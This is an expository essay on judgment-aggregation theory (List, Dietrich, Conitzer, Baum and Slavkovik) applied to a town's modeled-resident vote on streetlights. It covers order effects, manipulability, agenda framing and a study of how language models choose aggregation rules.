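| Order | First judgment | Second judgment | Third judgment, forced by the other two | Lights |
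|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | p (68 votes) | q (67) | r (35) | off |
| r, p, q | not-r (65) | p (68) | not-q (33) | on |
| r, q, p | not-r (65) | q (67) | not-p (32) | on |

The other three orders give the same three results, because any two of the town's majority judgments rule out the third. Whoever chooses the last question therefore chooses which majority to overrule. Under the ranked-agenda rule, the designer does not make this choice, because the rule starts with the largest majority. Here, that puts the verdict last.

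List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, proved that changing the order of decisions can reverse a group's answer on some proposition exactly when its initial judgments are inconsistent. In his example, a three-member government considers spending more on education, health care and defense. Each increase has two supporters. All three members oppose a tax rise but agree that making all three increases would require one. If the government votes on spending first, it has to raise taxes against every member's wishes, and if it votes on taxes first, it has to give up whichever increase comes last.

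A fixed order needs a justification, and List suggests several: some propositions are reasons for others, the law may require respect for precedent, or reversing an earlier decision may cost too much. The first justification supports the order p, q, r. But the town's three questions were ordered by when they arrived, in January, February and March. The cost of replacing a scrapped generator might justify keeping the February decision, but there is no similar cost to justify keeping the January answer, which was given on a form.

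Order can also affect a single person's conclusion. List imagines someone inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their own lives, that this freedom makes compulsory national service unjustifiable, that such service reduces youth crime, and that reducing crime would justify it. He rejects national service if he starts from freedom and accepts it if he starts from crime. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use this model to explain why people's choices change with how a problem is presented. A modeled resident with inconsistent inclinations could likewise give a different verdict depending on which premise the system raised first, before any votes were combined.

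### When a false answer helps

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if, in some profile, a person who disagrees with the group about a proposition could change the group's judgment on it to match hers by submitting a judgment set that isn't her own. They prove that, under universal domain, a rule is non-manipulable if and only if it satisfies independence and monotonicity.

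One half of the proof is short. Under independence, a stakeholder can affect the group's judgment on a proposition r only through her own answer on r. Under monotonicity, misstating that answer can't move the group toward her real view.

For the other half, suppose a rule violates independence. Then there are two profiles in which the same people accept r but the group judges r differently. If we turn one profile into the other by changing one person's judgment set at a time, the group's judgment on r must flip at some step, although that person's own judgment on r stays the same. She disagrees with the group either before or after the flip, and she could end the disagreement by submitting her other judgment set. If a rule violates monotonicity, one more person accepting r can make the group reject it, so that person could get r accepted by reporting that she rejects it.

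Voting on the verdict alone and the veto rule both pass this test. The premise-based procedure passes it only for the premises. Suppose the lighting system uses that procedure and records 18 of the 32 residents who accept only q as rejecting q. Support for q falls to 49, and the lights stay on instead of going off. The 18 already wanted the lights on, so their recorded verdicts are still correct, and their new answers obey the linking rule. Checking the verdicts or the consistency of the answers would therefore not reveal the change. The distance-based rule is even more vulnerable, since three such records would be enough to keep the lights on.

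Whether people would use such an opportunity depends on what they want. Dietrich and List distinguish people who care only about the group's verdict from people who care only about its judgments on the premises. Under the premise-based procedure, people who care only about the premises have no reason to misreport their judgments, because the 18 would have to make the group deny something they believe. But someone who cares only about keeping the lights on can never lose by denying both premises. If all 65 opponents did so, the lights would stay on, just as in a direct vote on r. Dietrich and List prove that the premise-based procedure and the direct vote have matching equilibria of this kind whenever the verdict requires all the premises to be true, or at least one of them. For Pettit's purposes, this is worse than a direct vote, because the town would also publish two reasons that two thirds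 of its residents think are false.

Computational difficulty offers little protection against false reports. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* proves that finding out whether a false report would help is NP-complete under the premise-based procedure, but that is a worst-case result, and in the town a subtraction is enough to find out. Rules that are safe from false reports also have a moral drawback. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* proves that no such rule can satisfy its condition for protecting the worst-off person, or its condition for keeping people about equally satisfied.

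### Who could change a modeled vote

In an ordinary vote, 18 people would have to agree to lie and then keep to the agreement. This is easier with modeled residents, but how much easier depends on who is trying.

Residents can shape the data about themselves. On a platform that builds agents from interviews, a resident who expects safe streets could tell the interviewer that she is afraid of the dark. A message in a neighborhood group might persuade 17 others to do the same. But if the system reuses her answers, her lie will also count in favor of keeping the generator, even if she thinks it is a waste of money. Someone could also register invented residents, and 35 of them denying q would defeat it.

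Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe a similar problem with ratings. An evaluator thinks a chatbot's response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects the only two other evaluators to give it 6 each. If she reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, which is closer to her own view. The median would be 6 whatever she reported, so a developer who used medians would remove her reason to exaggerate.

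The designer doesn't need anyone's cooperation to change the result. An instruction to take residents' fear of crime seriously might be enough to change 18 answers, and a switch to a new underlying model could do the same unintentionally. Dietrich and List's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns one person changing her own answers. Even under a vote on the verdict, which is safe in their sense, a designer who wanted the lights off could record 16 opponents as supporters and win by 51 to 49. Those 16 could see that the system had recorded their verdicts wrongly. The 18 in the premise-based case would find their verdicts recorded as they expected, and would notice the change only if they read their recorded reasons.

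A system that writes its own questions can change the result without misrepresenting anyone. Suppose the town's charter requires a vote on the premises. If the system asks about the benefit and safety separately, both premises pass and the lights go off. If it asks a single question, whether turning the lights off would bring a worthwhile benefit and leave the streets safe, only 35 residents say yes and the lights stay on. No resident would find an error in her own answers to either version.

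Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, asks which rules are immune to manipulation through the choice of questions. The central conditions are independence and respect for any consensus among the people, even one only implicit in their judgments. He proves that for almost all agendas, only dictatorships satisfy both. A designer therefore can't expect to find a rule that makes the choice of questions harmless.

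The same difficulty arises when people choose among options. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 52% of a group prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If somebody lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly, the Indian restaurant wins with 48%. Some voting rules prevent this, and Conitzer and colleagues think such rules matter for chatbots, whose candidate responses are often nearly identical.

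### Leaving the rule to a language model

A designer might try to avoid these choices by giving a language model everyone's views and asking what the group should do. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested how models respond to such requests. Each case consisted of two people's ratings of five options. Du generated 1,000 cases at random and took another 1,000 from real film ratings. In 1,200 of these cases, two standard rules favor different options. One picks the option with the highest total rating. The other, called least misery, compares options by the lower of their two ratings and picks the highest.

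In one case, the first person gave the five options 0, 4, 1, 4 and 2, and the second gave them 4, 2, 9, 4 and 2. The third option has the highest total, 10, but the first person gave it only 1. The fourth totals 8, with 4 from each person. When Du told the models to choose a reasonable method themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.6 Plus recommended the third option and Claude Sonnet 5 recommended the fourth.

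These three models answered every case under three sets of instructions, which produced 18,000 responses. With no instruction about who should choose the rule, GPT recommended a single option in 93.3% of the 1,200 conflicting cases, Claude in 97.9% and Qwen in 96.1%. When the user told the model not to decide how to trade off the two people's preferences, only one of 3,600 responses made that tradeoff. In nearly all the others, the model explained which option each approach would favor and asked the user which approach to take. When the user told the model to choose a method, it always recommended an option.

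The next table shows how often the models' recommendations in the conflicting cases matched the highest total. Almost all the others matched least misery.

| Ratings | Who chooses the rule | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not stated | 95.5% | 43.9% | 59.2% |
| Random | the model | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
| Films | not stated | 55.6% | 26.9% | 60.9% |
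| Films | the model | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

All three models made no mistakes in 1,500 trials when Du told them which rule to use, so the differences don't come from an inability to apply the rules. The models also don't have settled rules of their own, since repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation in 8% of cases for GPT, 20% for Claude and 10% for Qwen. A designer who leaves the choice of rule to a model may therefore get different rules on different runs.

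Du's cases are much simpler than the town's, with only two people, numerical ratings and no reasons, so they don't show whether a model given the town's tallies would follow the premises or the verdict. But they suggest that it would probably pick an answer without mentioning the choice, and that a plain instruction could make it ask.

### Does voting avoid the moral choices?

Developers often turn to people's combined judgments because no moral theory commands general agreement. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this only relocates the moral choices, often to a place where they are harder to see. Somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to measure them and which procedure to use. To show where such choices arise, they divide a machine's moral decision into three stages:

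- Evaluation identifies the factors that matter morally and judges how each option fares on them. In the town, somebody has to decide that the benefit and safety matter, and whether the look of the old town does too.
- Assessment sorts the options into permissible and impermissible ones. The town needs a standard for how safe is safe enough.
- Decision selects a permissible option and carries it out. If no option is permissible, the system might take the least objectionable one, ask a person or wait.

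One example is a system that moderates social media and must decide whether to remove the Vietnam War photograph known as "Napalm Girl". The picture shows a naked child, but it is in the public domain and historically important. In a simplified scoring, removing it has one factor in its favor and one against, while leaving it up has two in its favor and one against. If an option needs two favorable factors to be permissible, only leaving it up qualifies. If a single unfavorable factor rules out an option, neither qualifies. The choice of rule arises before anyone votes. In a vote, each user would weigh the factors privately, and the system would also need a way to combine their answers.

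Baum and Slavkovik also think some decisions shouldn't go to a vote. If a person considers nudity wrong and wants her phone to block it, other people's votes shouldn't override her choice. They don't reject collective procedures, but they want designers to justify using them on moral grounds.

They present this as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, who argue that social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, should guide AI alignment. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers already combine people's views. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, and developers train a reward model on the comparisons as if they all reflected one true standard plus some noise. When people really disagree, this method is an obscure and possibly flawed way of combining their preferences.

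Conitzer and colleagues would make the rule explicit. In one proposal, a system generates many candidate responses, predicts how a representative set of people would rate each, and gives the response that wins a simulated vote. They expect explicit methods to be fairer, to miss fewer relevant facts and to be more widely accepted.

Their example shows how much the outcome then depends on the rule. Of 23 people ranking options A, B and C, four choose the order ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA.

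| Rule | How it works here | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out, then A beats B by 12 to 11 | A |
| Ranked pairs | Majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the rule drops the narrowest majority, for A over B | B |
| Borda count | Two points for each first place and one for each second give C 25, B 24 and A 20 | C |

The two papers' positions are closer than Baum and Slavkovik suggest. Conitzer and colleagues leave open who the stakeholders are, how to weigh their input and whether democratic norms such as anonymity should apply to AI, and they don't claim that voting removes the moral choices.

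The remaining disagreement is about what it would take to answer these questions. Conitzer and colleagues think social choice theory is well placed to help, along with other research. Baum and Slavkovik think the answers also need a moral defense that no list of formal properties can supply. Both papers, for example, give reasons for giving some people more weight. Conitzer and colleagues mention evaluators with more experience, while Baum and Slavkovik mention people whose background or lived experience shapes their moral perspective. In the town, the first idea might favor lighting engineers, and the second might favor people who live on the darkest streets. A theorem can show what follows from either weighting, but not which group deserves more weight.

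Baum and Slavkovik are right about this, but relocating a moral choice can still be worthwhile. Before residents know the tallies, they can discuss whether to vote on the premises or the verdict without knowing which side each rule would favor. Once they know the tallies, the 65 who want the lights on have a motive to support a vote on the verdict, and the 35 who want them off have a motive to support a vote on the premises, so a vote on the rule would amount to another vote on the lights.

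### What disclosing the rule would settle

If the town publishes the questions, their order, the linking rule, the aggregation rule and the default before it consults the modeled residents, nobody can pick a rule to suit the tallies. Anyone who has the tallies can check the result. A resident who loses can also see whether another rule would have given a different answer and, if so, object to the rule.

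A language model's explanation isn't enough for this purpose. Du cites earlier research in which models' explanations of their group recommendations did not clearly match the recommendations. The town could avoid this problem by using ordinary software to count the votes and apply the published rule.

Disclosure would not reveal the 18 false records, because the system would have applied its rule correctly to the wrong answers. Residents need to see and correct both the reasons and the verdicts recorded for them. A published list of questions would not show which reasons its author left out, unless residents could propose others. A resident who thinks safety should outweigh any majority could also understand the rule fully and still reject it.

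Publishing the rule also lets people see which false answers would help them. Conitzer and colleagues note that voters have less incentive to misreport when they don't know the rule or one another's votes, but warn that a designer often can't guarantee that they won't find out. Secrecy would hinder only the residents, because the designer already knows the rule and can change far more answers than any resident can.
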